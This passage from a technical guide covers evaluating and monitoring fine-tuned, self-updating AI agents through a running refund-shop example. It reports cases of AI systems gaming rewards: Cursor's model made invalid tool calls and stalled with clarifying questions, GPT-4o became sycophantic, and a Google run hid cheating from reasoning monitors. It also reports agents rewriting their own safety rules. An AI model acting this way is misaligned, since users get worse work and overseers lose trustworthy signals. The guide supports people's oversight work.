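Some of the most useful results come from Pioneer Agent's other mode, which trains a model from scratch. The small Llama model stopped improving on trivia at 48.6%, and the system concluded that a model of that size couldn't store enough facts. Similarly, a model that handles refunds might be unable to remember every product's warranty terms and need a tool to look them up.

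More training data sometimes lowered scores. On a coding task, adding solutions written by GPT-4.1 reduced the score from 96.9% to 94.5%. On science questions, the model's best score was 72.6%, and later attempts with more data or different settings all scored lower. For conversation summaries, rewriting the system prompt helped more than any change to the training settings.

Each time the system added examples of missed spam to a spam filter's training set, the filter began to flag more ordinary messages. This stopped once the system also added hard negatives, which are ordinary messages that look like spam. Over three rounds, adding 55 well-chosen examples to a set of 4,458 raised the F1 score from 0.983 to 0.997.

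Excluding poisonous examples from training doesn't stop users from sending such requests. For example, the system left out prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to take control of a model), so the harness still needs to protect the deployed model from them.

### NVIDIA's internal assistant

Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, describe a retraining loop at NVIDIA for the company's own assistant, which serves over 30,000 employees. A router sends each question to one of seven specialised components, such as the one for company policies. The assistant then rephrases the question, searches for documents and writes an answer. In three months, users gave 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down. The team sorted the thumbs down by cause:

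| Cause | Count | Share | Repair | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sent to the wrong component | 26 | 5.25% | Fine-tuned router | 96% → 96% |
| Question rephrased wrongly | About 16 | 3.2% | Fine-tuned rephrasing model | 73.8% → 77.5% |
| Everything else | 453 | 91.5% | None reported | – |

Shukla and colleagues don't give the same breakdown after the new models were deployed, so we don't know whether users met fewer failures of either kind. Even perfect repairs would have removed only about 8.5% of the thumbs down. Fine-tuning mainly saved time and money here, because the company could replace the router's 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one that took 70% less time, with no overall change in accuracy. The small model scored 14% without any adaptation, 86% after what the team calls prompt-tuning and 96% after fine-tuning.

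The rephrasing result is weaker evidence. The team chose four real mistakes, had a larger model generate 5,000 similar examples, and held back a tenth of them for testing. The gain of 3.7 points was therefore measured on synthetic questions much like those in the training set.

An LLM judge also flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong component, but only 32 were. The paper says the judge detected routing errors accurately "at a rate of 77%", when 77% is the share of its flags that were wrong. Training on all 140 as errors would have added more than three wrong labels for every correct one.

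### Cursor's coding model

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its own coding model much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens from live use of the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the training works best on data from the version being trained.

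Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report these results without starting rates, sample sizes or failure categories. Users may have sent fewer dissatisfied messages because the agent made fewer mistakes, or because it responded faster.

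### Failures that count as successes

Both companies learn from what users do, which can turn unnoticed failures into training examples. Suppose the refund shop trains its next model on every run that drew no complaint within a week. Version B produces 99 such runs out of 100, and in seven of them it paid the wrong account. Those seven are only about 7% of the training data, but the new model can learn which account to choose only from the 14 runs where the customer had two accounts. Half of those runs show the wrong choice, so the new model would learn the same mistake.

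NVIDIA's router may have had a milder form of this problem. Its training set included 729 "original" examples, exactly matching the number of thumbs-up ratings, so the team probably treated the routing of well-rated answers as correct. But employees may have given a thumbs up to wrong answers, for example about vacation days.

Ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour directly, as happened with the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in reinforcement learning. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

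OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. OpenAI trusted the positive user signals and completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April, the model was clearly misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

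The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured user approval, which training had just rewarded. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when user metrics look good. Its account is an early assessment and doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings. The refund shop would make a similar mistake if it trained its agent on customer ratings and then used ratings to judge whether the training worked. Checking where the money went would give it a measure that doesn't depend on customer ratings.

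### Learning to avoid the signal

Training can also teach an agent to avoid a penalty without fixing the fault. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Its Composer model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a successful edit earns 1, a failed one earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward for an honest attempt is:

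p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so a broken call earns more reward on any task the model will probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live training than in simulated training, because real users object when they don't get their work done. But users object only to tricks they notice, and Version B's customers would not object to being falsely told that their money was on its way.

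The shop can watch for avoidance by tracking every way the agent can end a refund request without paying, such as malformed calls, questions, refusals and handovers. If wrong payments fall by five per 100 requests and handovers rise by five, the agent may have learned to avoid customers with two accounts. That may be acceptable, but the agent hasn't learned to choose the right account.

Penalties on written reasoning carry a similar risk. Google found evidence of this in a small training run, unconnected with any production model, in which training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

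| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheats that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. Cheats that the agent didn't mention in its reasoning rose about fourfold, from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. An operator who searched the reasoning for words about cheating would have seen a fall of about 10%, even though the total had risen.

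In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention cheating less, although the evidence comes from one small run. If the shop uses an LLM judge to score training runs, it can give the judge the payment and the final reply but withhold the reasoning, so that staff can still use the reasoning for diagnosis.

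### Agents that rewrite their own rules

An agent can also change after release without any training. Some agents save notes, edit their own instructions or write new tools after a task, and use them in later tasks. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested how these changes affect safety in a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records.

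In each test, the agent first works through ordinary tasks with feedback and may update one part of itself: its rules, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. The researchers then switch off updating and give the agent new tasks that it can complete safely, such as sending someone only the details they need. A second agent with the same model but no updates does the same tasks. The study covered Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

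| Part the agent changed | Safety failures | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills | 134 of 240 (55.8%) | The agent reuses a procedure where it doesn't fit |
| Rules | 93 of 240 (38.8%) | A new "always" rule overrides an earlier safety rule |
| Memory | 89 of 240 (37.1%) | A note loses the context in which it applied |

One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

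The researchers had software rewrite each task up to five times to find cases where the updated agent failed and the unchanged one stayed safe. The unchanged agent therefore had no failures in the selected tests, and these percentages don't estimate how often such agents fail in use. Across all the versions tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). Only the updated agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one in 242. Updating therefore made the agents less safe overall, but by much less than the selected tests suggest.

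The ranking of the three parts also depends on the model. After changes to memory, Kimi failed 70% of the selected tests and Grok 18.8%. The updated agents were still more useful, completing 47.2% of the selected tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. Kimi judged the results for all three models, and the study doesn't show which individual note or tool caused a failure.

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the agent acts. On Kimi's runs, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs after changes to rules or memory, but only 54.8% after changes to tools, because a faulty tool can cause harm even when the reasoning looks harmless.

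A refund agent that is allowed to edit its own instructions could add "use the first account listed" after a customer complains about too many questions. That instruction would speed up later refunds but make some of them wrong. The shop can treat each edit as a new version of the agent, save the old files and run the regression tests before the edit takes effect. It should also keep the account check and the payment permissions in code that the agent cannot change.

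## Separating the effect of fine-tuning from other changes

Suppose the shop releases a fine-tuned refund agent in March, and by June the failure rate has risen. The training may be at fault, but other things may have changed in those three months too:

| What changed | Example | Where the shop can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | A sale brings in more returned gifts | Share of each kind of request |
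| Users' habits | Customers learn that the agent is quick and bring it harder problems | Requests from returning customers |
| Tools | The payment service renames a field | Tool version in the trace |
| Documents | A new refund policy comes into force | Hash of the retrieved text |
| Harness | An engineer shortens the time limit | Code version |
| Provider's base model | The provider alters the model or its servers but keeps the name | A fixed set of requests, sent every day |
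| Judge | The shop switches to a newer LLM judge | A fixed set of human-labelled traces |

The shop's version records cover the changes it makes itself, but it has to look for the others.

### Hosted models that change

An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 by asking each whether 1,000 numbers were prime. Half of the numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version had largely stopped writing out its reasoning, and it called nearly 99% of the numbers composite. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period. OpenAI offered both versions under separate dates, so a company that had selected the March version by date could have kept using it for a while.

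Fixed names do not guarantee a fixed model either. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x", requested one token in reply, and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. They then compared each window of 24 samples with the next:

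S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average log probability in the two windows, and n is the number of tokens. These values fluctuate even if nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, although Nebius told them that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new server software, and it works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On the gateway OpenRouter, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. But it costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, so the shop could use it as an alarm and run a fuller test when it goes off.

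One changed answer is much weaker evidence. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. The paper suggests that the provider changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but randomness in the model's output could produce the same result.

### When the mix of requests changes

The shop's own requests can change even more than its model. Suppose simple requests fall from 80% to 60% of the total after the release:

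| | Share before | Failure rate before | Share after | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 80% | 2% | 60% | 2% |
| Hard requests | 20% | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| All requests | 100% | 5.6% | 100% | 7.6% |

The overall failure rate rises by two points, although the agent has improved on hard requests and is no worse on simple ones. The shop can correct for the change in mix by applying the new failure rates to the old mix, which gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 16% = 4.8%.

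In general, let wₖ and vₖ be the old and new shares of request type k, and fₖ and gₖ its old and new failure rates. The change in the overall rate then has two parts:

Σ vₖgₖ − Σ wₖfₖ = Σ wₖ(gₖ − fₖ) + Σ (vₖ − wₖ)gₖ

The first part is the change in failure rates at the old mix, −0.8 points in this example. The second part is the effect of the new mix, +2.8 points. The same formula works for a single failure mode if fₖ and gₖ are the rates of that mode.

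The size of the improvement depends on which mix the shop uses. At the new mix, the old agent would have failed 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2% of requests, so the new one is 1.6 points better, not 0.8. The new mix is better for deciding whether to keep the new agent, because it reflects the requests the agent now receives. For a chart covering many months, the shop needs to use one mix throughout.

The request types must not depend on what the agent does. If the shop called a request "hard" whenever the run took more than ten steps, an agent that learned to use fewer steps would cause some hard requests to be counted as simple. The customer's first message and the number of accounts on file are safer criteria. The adjustment misses changes within a type, such as hard requests becoming harder. The improvement that remains after adjustment could also come from a better lookup tool rather than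 the training.

### Replaying the same tasks with both models

Paired replay removes the mix from the comparison by giving both models the same recorded tasks. Suppose the shop replays 1,000 refunds, with the same harness and tools for both models:

| | Tuned model correct | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model correct | 895 | 25 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 40 |

The tuned model fixes 40 tasks and newly breaks 25, so the success rate rises from 92.0% to 93.5%. McNemar's test shows whether a gap between fixes and breaks could easily be chance. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains, it ignores the tasks on which the two models agree. With b fixes and c breaks, the statistic is:

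χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 3.46

If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06). An exact calculation gives about 8%. Both figures are above the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence that the tuned model is better overall is only suggestive.

The 25 tasks that broke matter more than the net gain of 15. A model that fixed 15 tasks and broke none would have the same success rate but be much safer to release. Customers whose requests used to work will notice the new failures, and staff may have stopped checking those requests. The new failures may also be more harmful than the ones that were fixed, for example if the 40 fixed tasks used to time out and the 25 broken ones now make wrong payments. Staff can read 25 traces in a day and look for a common cause, such as requests for an exchange.

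Researchers call such breaks negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides their number by the total number of tasks, which gives 2.5% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of tasks the old model got right, which gives 2.7%. The two rates differ greatly if the old model was poor. If it had solved only 100 of the 1,000 tasks, the same 25 breaks would give rates of 2.5% and 25%.

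Sheng and Lu studied six updates of open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each update raised average accuracy by between 4 and 29 points but still produced negative flips. On a coding test of 164 tasks, the new model in each of the five updates between comparable versions failed 10 to 17 tasks that its predecessor had solved. An older study, *MUSCLE* (2024), found more negative flips when the overall gain was smaller. This is a concern for a company that retrains often, since the gain from each update is likely to be small.

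Predicting which requests will break is difficult. In Sheng and Lu's tests, the new model's low confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often on code. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one of the three cases they describe, this caught 29.4% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two showed no clear net gain, because the old model also gets some requests wrong that the new one gets right.

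Some breaks happen by chance. If 100 of the 1,000 tasks each fail half the time, rerunning an unchanged agent produces 25 fixes and 25 breaks on average. The shop should therefore also replay the old model against itself, like the placebo that Canale and Soulis use, and run each apparent break several times. It should rerun the old model even on tasks with a recorded result. Otherwise, if it has chosen past failures for the replay, some will succeed the second time by luck and the shop will wrongly credit the tuned model.

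### Where replay stops working

A replay must not pay real refunds. One solution is mock replay, described in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), in which the new model receives the recorded tool results and no tool runs. This works as long as the new model makes the same calls as the old one. If the old model looked up an order and the new model first looks up the customer, the recording contains no result for that call. Similarly, the recording contains no customer reply to a question that the old agent never asked.

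*The Replay Gap* (2026) measured how far runs diverge after a switch between a smaller and a larger model. On a scale where 0 means identical actions, the average difference was between 0.58 and 0.95 after a switch, compared with 0.09 to 0.72 when the same model continued. The difference was larger after a switch in every matched comparison. Faulty reconstruction can't explain this, because only one of 11,702 replayed actions gave a different return code. A fine-tuned model may stay closer to its predecessor than these two models did to each other, but the shop can't assume that old tool results will fit the new model's runs.

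The alternative is a restored test copy of the tools, which responds to whatever the agent does, like the copy the shop uses to replay a single failed step. *Trace2Eval* (2026) rebuilds coding agents' workspaces from their traces and checks each one by repeating the original tool calls and comparing the results with the recorded ones. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) rejects a replay if a fingerprint of the restored state doesn't match.

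These checks prevent false comparisons, but the tasks that pass them may be unrepresentative. If refunds that involve an outside bank are the hardest to restore, they will be missing from the results. The shop should count the rejected tasks by type and test the missing types in live use.

### Comparing four designs

Replay with one harness can't separate every cause, and a live comparison may be necessary. These designs answer different questions:

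| Design | What it separates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new model crossed with old and new harness | The model, the harness and their combination | Needs four sets of runs |
| Random assignment of live requests | The new version from outside changes over time | Slow for small effects, and customers suffer the errors |
| Unchanged reference agent | Outside changes from changes to the agent | A hosted reference may itself change |
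| Several training runs with different random seeds | The training method from luck in one run | Multiplies the cost of training |

The crossed design is useful when the shop releases a new model and a new harness together. Suppose these are the failures in 1,000 replayed tasks:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 70 |
| Tuned model | 65 | 35 |

The full release removes 45 failures. The new model alone removes 15 and the new harness alone removes 10. The other 20 disappear only when the two are combined, which is called an interaction (35 − 65 − 70 + 80 = −20).

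The effect of a harness can depend heavily on the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same 63 command-line tasks. Claude solved 36 and GPT 31 in the OpenHands harness, but Claude solved only 19 and GPT 38 in the PI harness. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance, since each task counted once, but GPT's lead in PI was 19 tasks. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave an answer than in how good its answers were, so the harness is a good place to look first if the refund agent starts to leave more runs unfinished.

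The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the agent's tools. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained small models on simulated household tasks, then merged 13 tools into five with new names and the same functions. Models trained in a harness that gave little guidance performed drastically worse after the change, although some had previously done about as well as models trained with more guidance. The training and the tool update cause such a failure together, but an operator might blame only one of them. Replaying old tasks with the old tools would not reveal the problem.

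Random assignment compares the versions at the same time, with the same tools, documents and mix of requests. The shop should assign customers rather than single requests, so that nobody switches versions halfway through a problem. It also has to measure the judge's errors separately for each version. The main difficulty is the number of requests needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 8.0% to 6.5%, the shop needs about 4,700 requests per version, which would take 94 days at 100 requests a day split between the two versions. A paired replay with the same proportion of fixes and breaks as before would need about 2,300 tasks.

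A reference agent keeps the old weights, prompt and harness, and handles a small random share of requests. In the task-mix example, its failure rate would rise from 5.6% to 9.2% while the tuned agent's reached 7.6%. The shop would see that the increase came from outside the agent, without defining request types. The shop can keep an open model's weights unchanged on its own servers, but it can't guarantee that a hosted model's weights will stay the same. A renamed tool may also break the old prompt, and the reference agent would then no longer show how the old agent would have performed with ordinary maintenance.

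Results can vary a lot between runs, so training with different random seeds helps in judging the training method. The shop can also train a version on the original model's own answers, as Fraser and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the tickets from that of the training process.

### Searching for differences nobody expected

These designs all compare failures that the shop already measures. Model diffing instead means searching for differences between two models without a list of what to look for. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chats. A language model described how each pair of replies differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model turned each group into a hypothesis such as "the new model uses more tables". An LLM judge then tested every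 hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

In one test, the researchers compared a small Qwen model with a version fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. The method found the harmful advice, which appeared in only 3.4% of the new pairs. It also found that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68 as a side effect. In another test, the method found an undocumented increase in the use of tables between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

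It failed on a model fine-tuned to assume that the user was female, because few of the prompts gave the model any reason to reveal this assumption. A second method, which compared text features identified by another model, also missed it. The shop should therefore use its own refund requests as prompts and include tool calls in the comparison. The tuned agent might, for instance, have stopped checking customers' identities, and nearly every refund would still be correct. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) notes that outcome checks alone can miss a dropped step like this, and adds checks on the trace.

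A company with access to the model's internals has more options. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' probabilities for each token and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. These tokens often reveal the purpose of the training, even when the models are processing text unrelated to it. Other methods compare the weights or the activations directly, but according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), nobody had previously compared these two approaches. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes its method as a first step that needs to be followed by rigorous validation. None of these methods can rule out other differences between the models.

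### A schedule for the refund shop

Rao and colleagues list the best timing for monitoring among the field's open questions, so the following schedule is a proposal, not an established standard:

| When | What to measure | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Paired replay of at least 1,000 randomly chosen refunds, plus the old model against itself | Read every break, and delay the release if any involve wrong payments |
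| Before release | Harmful requests, and tasks other than refunds | Compare refusals and lost skills with the old model |
| Before release | Model diffing on refund requests | Turn each confirmed problem into a permanent test |
| First weeks | 10% of customers on the tuned agent, chosen at random, with a check on every receiving account | Switch back if serious failures appear |
| First weeks | Request mix, reference agent and daily fixed requests | Separate outside changes from the agent's own |
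| First weeks | 50 random traces a week from each version, labelled by people | Find new failure modes and measure the judge's errors again |
| Each retraining | All the tests from before release, with two or three random seeds | Compare with the previous version and with the first release |

The first weeks can reveal only large problems. If the tuned agent gets 10% of 100 daily requests, it handles about 140 in two weeks. Even if none of them leads to a wrong payment, the true rate of wrong payments could be as high as 2%. The shop can then gradually raise the tuned agent's share and keep a small group of customers on the reference agent.

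Teams will also need to check which alarms are genuine. In a pilot of the monitoring system *AgentEval* (2026), 8 of the 23 flagged regressions were genuine, 12 were borderline and 3 were false. A new prompt template caused one of the genuine regressions, and the team reverted the template within hours. Dar suggests adding an automatic check for each fault once it is understood, and producing regular reports on surprising behaviour in new runs.

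The shop should rerun its pre-release tests whenever the provider makes a change, even if the shop has changed nothing itself. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that whenever a provider releases a new model version, the operator should suspend the agent until it has tested the new version and built a new baseline. For refunds, the shop could instead have staff approve payments until the replay is finished.

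The comparison with the first release helps detect slow decline. If each of five retrainings makes the agent one point worse at address changes, each loss may be too small to detect, but the five-point total is much easier to see.
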